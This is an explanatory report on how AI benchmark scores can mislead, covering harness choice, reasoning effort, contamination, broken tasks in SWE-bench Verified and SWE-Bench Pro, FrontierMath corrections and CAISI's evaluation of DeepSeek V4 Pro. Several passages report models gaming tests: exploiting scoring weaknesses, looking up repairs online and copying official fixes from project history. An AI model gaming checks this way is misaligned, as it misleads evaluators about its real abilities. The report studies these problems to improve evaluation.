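C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tries out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong. With three correct tries out of ten on a task, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The tester then averages the results over all tasks. Using the observed 30% as p in 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 83%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

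A dispute over Grok 3 in February 2025 was about these rules. xAI published a chart in which two versions of Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini on the mathematics competition AIME 2025. The top of each Grok bar showed the model's score when its answer to each question was chosen by majority vote from 64 attempts. OpenAI staff objected that the chart left out o3-mini's score under the same rule, and that o3-mini had beaten both Grok models on single attempts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. Those charts compared OpenAI's own models with one another, so his reply did not answer the objection. By the end of 2025 the top models were getting nearly every question right, so the exam no longer separates them.

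### Reasoning effort and spending

More reasoning does not reliably raise a score. Kapoor and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the models scored no higher at the higher level. But this evidence is limited, because the "high" setting gave the Claude models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning and some of the tests had fewer than 50 tasks.

A harness can also use more tokens without improving the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites two results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model scored 52.1% using 256.9 million input tokens with one harness, and 57.8% using 3.9 million with the other.

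A chart that plots score against cost makes such cases obvious. The systems worth considering lie along its upper edge, where no other system scores as high for less money. Kapoor and colleagues drew these charts for nine tests, and the most expensive run was on the edge in only one. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how a preview of OpenAI's o3 performed at two levels of spending on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles run by ARC Prize. With six samples per task, o3 scored 75.7% at an estimated $26 per task. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. Between the two o3 results, each tenfold increase in cost added about five percentage points on average. Across the 100 tasks, the higher level of spending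 cost roughly $38,000 more for each additional task solved.

### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the o3 it released

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, independent tests gave much lower scores than the company had announced in December. OpenAI had claimed 25% on FrontierMath (Crouse, *OpenAI’s o3*, 2025), but Epoch AI measured about 10%. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

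Epoch AI suggested that its result differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, 180 rather than 290 (quoted in Gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers*, 2025). It had given much the same reasons for an earlier gap, when OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini with a Python tool and Epoch AI measured 11% with its own harness (*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*).

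OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, that it had been adjusted for chat and products, and that it ran with less computing power. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. These puzzles are meant for training, and ARC Prize had disclosed their use in December, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they helped.

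ARC Prize also tested the released model at high effort, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%. ARC Prize left these runs off its leaderboard because there were too few answers. It also warned that the answers returned earliest were more accurate than the later ones, so the 82% probably overstates the model's ability.

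None of this shows that OpenAI misreported a score. The December results came from an unreleased system run with a very large amount of computing power, and the April results came from a cheaper product with the same name. The announcement was still a poor guide for anyone planning to use o3, because customers could not buy the system that produced the December scores.

The best models have since scored much higher on both tests. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and 88% on the hardest, in Epoch AI's standard harness at maximum effort. It gives GPT-5.5 about 75% on the hardest tier, although OpenAI's launch page listed only 39.6% for the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro. The newer figures are for version 2 of that tier, so they are not comparable with the older ones.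 On the first ARC-AGI test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% in December 2025 for less than $12 a task.

### A common harness or each developer's own

An independent tester has to choose whether to run every model in the same harness or run each in the harness its developer recommends. On SWE-Bench Pro, that choice reversed the order of two leading models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran all models in a plain command-line harness called Terminus-2. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' own.

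| SWE-Bench Pro score (%) | Common harness | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | 53.4 |

Opus leads by 6.2 points in the common harness, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 in the developers' own figures. CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and got 54.7%, so the harness accounts for a little over half of the gap between CAIS's result in the common harness and OpenAI's figure. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in the family, scored almost 15 points higher in Codex.

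Epoch AI considers a shared harness usually good enough for comparing models. It warns that a harness customised for each model may end up tuned to the test. A shared harness also removes one problem with borrowed scores, which is that the models may have been run under different rules.

Critics of this approach can object that a common harness is not neutral if some models were trained with other tools. Liu and Han cite a finding by Thangarajah and colleagues that models trained on one harness lost up to 29 points in another. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that a model solved 10 to 12 more tasks on one test after training inside a particular harness. On a different test of 89 tasks, run in a standard harness, one trained version solved an average of 18.3 tasks, compared with 18.7 for the untrained model. Both the test and the harness had changed, so the harness may not be the only reason the gain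 disappeared.

Newer models can still score differently depending on the software used to run them. The newsletter AI Realist cites GPT-5.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which were 83.1% in Codex and 78.0% in Terminus 2 at the same reasoning effort. Whether 78.0% is a fair measure of GPT-5.5 depends on how a company will use the model. The higher score is more relevant if the company will use Codex, but if it plans to connect the model to its own software, it needs to know that the model may perform worse without OpenAI's tools.

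*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that developers should either disclose the harness or hold it fixed. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. CAIS measured 51.4% for the same model, and Anthropic reported 51.6%. All four scores can be correct, but none is definitive. The most informative solution is to publish results from both a standard harness and a custom one, as Epoch AI now does for some models on SWE-bench Verified. Ranking the models themselves would require testing them in several common harnesses, as Hardy and colleagues recommend.

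Both approaches depend on the tester knowing which model is answering. Critics complained in June 2026 that a hosted service may combine several models under one name, in which case even a common harness would not isolate a model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some hosting services replaced a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, without telling users. Epoch AI found that one service did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to hosting services, so the model performed the same at all three settings. These cases do not show that developers secretly combine models, but an outsider can test only the output of a closed service and would need the developer's records to know what produced it.

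## Checking the test for leaked answers and faulty questions

A carefully run test can still give a misleading score if the model has seen the answers or the questions are faulty. Contamination, which is a model's exposure to a test's questions or answers in training or during the test, usually makes scores too high. Faulty questions more often make scores too low, because correct answers earn no credit. Two widely used coding tests, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, had both problems. OpenAI endorsed and then abandoned each within two years.

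### How answers reach a model

Developers train models on large amounts of public text and code, and many tests are drawn from the same material. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, are real faults in open-source programs. The repairs are online, along with discussions and release notes that describe them. A developer who keeps the test itself out of the training data may still train on the repairs and their descriptions.

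A model can also get the answers during the test. If it has web access, it may find a published solution, even to a question newer than its training data. The people who set up the test may leave answers in files the model can open. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found such a file in its own set-up of a cybersecurity test. Sometimes the question itself contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues, who read through successful repairs on SWE-bench and found that for 32.67% of them, the fault report or its comments contained the solution.

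Models sometimes pass a task without solving it, by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. CAISI used an AI tool to search its own logs for such cases, and people checked the successful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini had exploited the scoring on 5 of 498 tasks and its o3 had looked up the repair on 2, while the other three models had done neither. These cases could have added only about one point to a score. But several models exploited the scoring on a cybersecurity test with just 15 tasks, where each task is worth almost 7 points.

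CAISI found that successful attempts were rare on most tests but failed attempts were much more common. It published these results in late 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's models, which may succeed more often.

### Ways to detect a leak

The most direct way to check for leaked answers is to search the training data for the test's text, which usually only the developer can do. Ganhotra's article on coding leaderboards cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who sorted the questions in two programming tests by their similarity to training text. Models did 32 to 62.5% better on the most similar questions than on the least similar. Ganhotra treats this as evidence that the models were trained on test material, and it probably is, but questions that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier. A search for exact text also misses translated or reworded copies, so finding nothing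 does not prove that the test didn't leak.

Outsiders can instead compare a model's answers with the official ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer set of coding tests, did this for successful solutions and found them far too different from the official ones to have been copied word for word. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. A model could remember the idea behind a repair and write it in different code.

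Statistical methods check for leaks using the probability that a model assigns to a text, which tends to be higher for text from its training data. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), results for a single question can be noisy, so researchers pool many questions and compare them with a set that the model cannot have seen. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that seen and unseen text can still be hard to tell apart in modern models. Most companies that sell access to closed models also do not reveal these probabilities.

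Testers can also reword the questions. A lower score may mean that the model had memorized the originals, or that the new wording is harder to understand. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a more informative version by Kong and colleagues, who heavily altered faulty programs and checked whether a model still produced the original repair. If it does so even though that repair no longer fits the altered program, the model most likely memorized it.

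Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the date its training data ends. LiveCodeBench dates its programming problems for this purpose. A sharp drop at that date suggests a leak, because new questions are unlikely to become harder on that same day. A steady score is evidence against a leak but doesn't rule one out, because the newer questions may be easier. *BenchChecker* cites recent cybersecurity tests on which the date made little difference to scores.

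A recall probe asks a model for details that the question does not reveal. Liang and colleagues asked models which file needed repair without showing them how the program was organised. *Cross-Context Verification* reports that the models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time on programs outside the test. The second figure is essential because it shows how often a model can find the right file by guessing.

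In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts reveal a fault report to the model piece by piece, from the general to the specific, and record whether it can name the affected file, explain the logic of the repair or reproduce its code. The earlier the model produces the exact code, the harder it is to attribute that to reasoning. *Cross-Context Verification* asks for the same repair in separate sessions. This relies on a remembered answer staying the same and a reasoned one varying, which will fail for simple faults because any competent programmer would write the same line every time.

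A successful recall probe is strong evidence that the model has seen a particular answer, but it does not show how much this raised the model's score. An unsuccessful probe may only mean that the tester asked badly.

A private set of questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones can be used to estimate how many points a model gained from leaked answers, but it is hard to make the two sets equal. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks and 276 private ones drawn from the unpublished code of startups. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. GPT-5's drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but Opus's is less than two. GPT-5's drop still does not prove a leak, because the startups' programs may be harder to repair. SWE-Bench Pro also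 has a more closely matched set of 858 held-out tasks from other public projects, but Scale does not publish results for them on its leaderboards.

### SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to February 2026

Researchers published the original SWE-bench in 2023, using faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The scoring software runs two sets of hidden checks on each repair, one to see whether the fault is gone and one to see whether everything else still works. A repair must pass every check in both sets.

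The projects' programmers had written these checks to test their own repairs, so some of the checks rejected other correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It released these in August as SWE-bench Verified and later tracked scores on the test under its policy on severe risks.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 23 February, reported that 59.4% of these tasks were seriously flawed.

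| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checks demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
| Checks cover features that the task does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the checks load a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the checks cover all three even though the description covers only one.

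The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Progress may therefore have slowed because scores had little room left to rise, rather than because the models had stopped improving.

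OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a new setting in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the approximate version of Django that had introduced the setting.

OpenAI then tested how much GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall about the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and had it question the other models for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A second AI model judged how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. OpenAI staff reviewed the examples they published.

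All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or repairs from memory. Gemini's example is especially convincing because the prompt contained only the task's identification number, yet the model described the fault and gave the exact change to the code. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the original file word for word. The GPT-5.2 example is somewhat weaker because the prompt hinted at what the program should do when a username is missing, and a good programmer could have guessed much of the repair from that. But the model also included a condition about missing passwords, which the hint did not mention.

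OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the test. Its published evidence does not fully support this conclusion. In its post, OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall, so readers cannot estimate how much recall raised the scores. The flawed checks were still reason enough to stop using the test for models that scored around 80%.

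The checks could also be too lenient to show whether code was usable. The evaluator METR (2026) studied repairs made by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. It found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR did not take this as a fundamental limit on the agents, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

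### SWE-Bench Pro, February to July 2026

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The company's probes had also found some leaked tasks in that benchmark, but fewer, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to resist contamination. It took the public tasks from programs with "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale expected this to deter companies from training on the code. But the code is still publicly available online, so the protection depends entirely on developers choosing not to train on it. Scale also had experts add missing requirements to the task descriptions, which should have avoided some of the flaws found in SWE-bench Verified.

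The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Part of that rise came from looser test limits. The first runs were limited to $2 and 50 turns per task, which lowered the models' scores, according to the code repository for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5, the model that had scored 23.3%, reached 41.8% with no cost limit and 250 turns. That gain is about a third of the total rise, although the later run may also have used more reasoning effort. Wombatech, a website that compares scores on the test, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness. The best score on Scale's leaderboard at the time was 59.1%.

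In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents examined each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

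Many of the faults were the same as before, with checks that were too strict or tested unstated requirements. Some task descriptions also contradicted the checks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions one that asked for a single space where the hidden check required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

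A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. If 30% of the tasks are broken, there are about 219 broken tasks. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least about 75 broken tasks, or 34% of them. The two reviews give a range around that figure.

| Source of the estimate | Broken tasks | Fewest that the model passed | Share of broken tasks |
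|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| OpenAI's rounded 30% | 219 | 75 | 34% |
| Software engineers | 249 | 105 | 42% |

These are minimums because they assume the model solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of them, it must have passed 126 of the 219 broken tasks, or 58%.

Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy. OpenAI counted a task as broken if its checks were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks (about 30) according to the AI-assisted review, and 9.4% (about 69) according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 26 passes on other broken tasks would still be unexplained using the review's figures, or 36 using the engineers'.

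A model can sometimes pass a broken task without having seen a leaked answer. A check that accepts only one function name rejects many good repairs, but a model that follows the project's naming habits may, with some luck, choose the same name as the original programmer. A pass on the task with the two spaces is harder to explain, because a model that follows the instructions will fail. A model that passes either made a lucky mistake or had information from outside the task.

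That information could come from memory. OpenAI's probes in February had found some leaked SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and Ganhotra notes that Anthropic's screening of Claude Opus 4.7 flagged some tasks as possibly memorised.

A leaked answer could also come from the test environment. Datacurve, the startup behind the rival test DeepSWE, examined about 90 attempts per model on SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the official repair from the project's history in more than 12% of their attempts. Copied repairs accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. An AI model made the judgements, and Opus might have solved some of those tasks anyway. But CAIS also found that models could reach the answers during its own runs, and had to close the gaps before publishing results.

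Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much each explanation contributed, because the company has not published its list of broken tasks. Without that list, a score of 80.3% could mean anything from 72% to 100% on the 512 sound tasks. Developers would settle the question by also reporting a score on the clean part of a test, as Ganhotra proposes.

### The makers' response and the auditor's interests

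OpenAI had made SWE-bench Verified, which it criticised, but SWE-Bench Pro belongs to another company, Scale AI. Scale removed some outdated or unintended checks from SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, including ones that required the year to be 2025, according to the test's change log. In October, three months after the audit, Scale's page about the test still described it as free of contamination "by design" and did not mention OpenAI's findings.

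OpenAI also competes with the companies whose models the test ranks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the audit, dated 8 July, came out as OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had just overtaken GPT-5.5, and critics accused OpenAI of rejecting a test that it was no longer winning.

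Although the audit's timing is documented, the motive behind it is only suspected. OpenAI had already attached a warning about memorisation to its SWE-Bench Pro score in April, and others had reached similar conclusions about the test before the audit. In May, Datacurve reported that the test's checks were wrong on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, rejecting correct repairs in 24% of cases and accepting incorrect ones in 8.5%. If both figures are shares of all attempts reviewed, as their sum suggests, the test understated the models' average success rate by about 15 percentage points. Datacurve has a rival test, which gives it a reason to criticise this one, but it has published its data.

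Artificial Analysis, which does not sell a competing model, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June because some models had copied solutions. After the change, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. OpenAI therefore had something to gain from SWE-Bench Pro's decline. OpenAI's main finding is still credible because it was not the only one to give reasons for dropping the test, but the exact 30% figure would be more convincing if outsiders could check it.

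### The corrected FrontierMath

Private questions are less likely to leak, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath's problems private, though OpenAI has access to many of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them.

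After a full human review, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* confirms that the update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems (147 of 350). Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed the other 12, leaving 338 problems in the test. Errors were about as common in the hardest tier (19 of 50) as in the other three (128 of 300).

If every one of these errors had made the official answer wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the old version. Some of the errors may have been less serious, but scores rose after the correction. The rankings remained "broadly similar", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements. This would be expected if wrong official answers lower every strong model's score by about the same amount. The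 leaks in SWE-Bench Pro distorted the ranking more because, by Datacurve's count, Claude models used the leaked answers and the latest GPT models did not.

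## Comparing the claim with independent tests

An organisation that picks its own tests and runs every model itself can avoid many of the problems described so far, and its results sometimes differ sharply from the developer's. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case from spring 2026. On the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US government's CAISI found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

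### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine tests in five domains, and states that it had committed to them beforehand. Most of the tests are public, including SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and three sets of problems from school mathematics competitions. FrontierScience, which OpenAI developed, contains olympiad and research-level science questions. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges.

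CAISI counts the other two tests as held-out, meaning that models cannot have learned their questions. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The second is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the ARC-AGI test. ARC Prize calls this set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen it.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the maximum reasoning effort. On tasks that needed tools, every model ran in the same simple harness with the same token budget. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond to check that its set-up was not lowering the model's scores.

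| Test (score in %) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
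| Estimated ability (points) | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

DeepSeek's claim holds up on six of the nine tests, where V4 Pro's average is 0.7 points higher than Opus 4.6's. On the other three, which DeepSeek's report did not include, V4 Pro trails Opus by 14 to 17 points. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which tests should count, and much less about scores.

V4 Pro may have done worse on the three because DeepSeek had trained it towards the better-known public tests, or because it really was weaker at hacking, porting programs and solving abstract puzzles. CAISI's results cannot separate these explanations, since the three tests differ from the others in subject as well as in how familiar they were. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI's later report on another model lists CTF-Archive as a public test. (V4 Pro's 32% on it is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran only some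 of the challenges and filled in the rest statistically.)

### Turning nine scores into one

The last row of the table comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed for estimating students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' formula. Their formula let the steepness of the curve differ between tests, but CAISI keeps it the same for every task. This is the simplest version of the method, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model.

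A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, so a score of 50% on a hard test implies more ability than 50% on an easy one. CAISI used 35 models and 16 tests, including older ones, to place V4 Pro on the same scale as models from previous years.

Under the formula, a model's odds on a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). Dividing model A's odds by model B's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ and leaves e^(θ_A − θ_B). The formula therefore assumes that a stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

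CAISI converts ability into points on a scale like the one for chess ratings. In its report on V4 Pro, it equates 200 points with a threefold increase in the odds, and in a later report it equates 400 points with a tenfold increase. These are the same scale with different rounding, since two steps of 3.16 multiply to 10. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro (1260 − 800):

3^(460/200) = 12.5 and 10^(460/400) = 14.1

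GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 12 to 14 times V4 Pro's, and the higher figure probably fits CAISI's actual scale better. Each ability estimate has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18.

This does not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks. At a ratio of 14, the chances compare like this:

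| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The same advantage makes little difference to scores on easy tasks, which is why GPT-5.5 can lead by 34 points on PortBench and only 6 on GPQA Diamond. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes the advantage look smaller. Suppose V4 Pro had a 10% chance of success on half the tasks and a 90% chance on the other half, and GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high on every task. V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 would average 80%. The odds ratio calculated from those averages would be only 4, close to the 4.5 calculated from the PortBench scores.

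A single number for ability still misses a lot of the variation between tasks. V4 Pro equalled GPT-5.5 on PUMaC, where the formula would predict at least a small lead for GPT-5.5, but was far behind it on hacking. *Models*, a textbook chapter on these methods from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists as one caveat that a model may have several separate abilities (multidimensionality).

The overall result also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight so that mathematics, which has three of the nine tests, cannot dominate. But cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so each of those tests counts three times as much as a mathematics test. Under this weighting, the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed Opus badly make up half of the total, compared with a third if all nine tests were weighted equally.

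### Turning points into months

To express the gap as a length of time, CAISI plots each country's best models by ability and release date and fits a straight line through them. The lag is how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models are at now. For V4 Pro, the lag was about eight months, which was GPT-5's age at the time.

Converting a gap in points into months depends on how fast the frontier was moving, and its pace varied. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the same as V4 Pro, the American frontier gained 460 points between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and GPT-5.5's in April 2026. If Opus 4.6 was the frontier model when it came out in February, about 200 of those points took six months and the other 260 took two and a half. A 100-point gap would equal three months at the first pace and one month at the second.

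Epoch AI's figures show how much the choice of rule matters. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones on its capability index. Epoch AI describes this as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI calculated for reasoning models, an 8-point gain would take about seven months, but Epoch AI's headline estimate of the lag is four months.

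Epoch AI's figure of four months is an average over every day in the period. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. A model can therefore count as level even if its estimated score is lower. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. By those estimates it was at least five months behind, but under the 5% rule the two may well count as level. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimate, the average lag rose from four months to six.

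Any of these figures could be reported as "the gap", and all come from the same index. A gap in points is usually safer to quote, provided the reader knows what a point means.

### Objections to CAISI's result

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American companies being ahead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's 2025 announcement of its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models gave critics some grounds for this view. It had a headline about "shortcomings and risks" and discussed US national security as well as performance.

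The Decoder also points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the two countries, while Artificial Analysis' index shows a roughly constant one. This disagreement is a good reason to be careful about the trend, but less of a reason to doubt V4 Pro's position in April, since two indexes can agree about a current model and differ about earlier ones.

Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench's tasks, so they have to trust CAISI that the tasks are fair. When CAISI released the result, it had promised a detailed description but not yet published one. PortBench isn't the only evidence against DeepSeek's claim, though. V4 Pro did about as badly against Opus 4.6 on ARC Prize's puzzles, which CAISI didn't write, and on CTF-Archive, which is public.

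Committing to a list of tests in advance prevents CAISI from picking the ones V4 Pro happened to fail. A tester could still build the list around subjects in which Chinese models were already known to be weak. There is no sign that CAISI did this, but a tester could address the suspicion by publishing the list, and the weight given to each test, before the model comes out.

The cost comparison is the easiest part to criticise because it includes only one American model. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven tests, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved.

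Comparing models of similar ability is sensible, and GPT-5.4 mini, at 749 points, was a close match. But the rule excluded every American model that would have made V4 Pro's low price stand out. A buyer deciding between GPT-5.5 and the weaker V4 Pro could not tell from this comparison how much money V4 Pro would save.

Other evidence supports CAISI's estimate of the lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute later joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind on offensive hacking tasks. Britain is an American ally, so its involvement only partly answers the charge of national interest. An institute from a country with no leading AI company would be a better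 check.

CAISI's documented national interest is a reason to suspect bias in its results, but no bias has been shown. Some of its findings, including DeepSeek's lower cost on most tests, favour the Chinese company. On the evidence from spring 2026, six to eight months is a more believable estimate of V4 Pro's lag than two months, at least for anyone who gives hacking, programming and abstract reasoning as much weight as mathematics and science.

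### GLM-5.2 and the missing prompt

Two months later, CAISI tested another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees that it was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. CAISI judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

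The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within 2.1 points of each other on all seven software, science and mathematics tests given to both, although the comparison with GPT-5.2 seems to put GLM-5.2 clearly ahead. CAISI had matched V4 Pro with a model four months older than GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 did better on CTF-Archive, scoring 39.3% to V4 Pro's estimated 32%.

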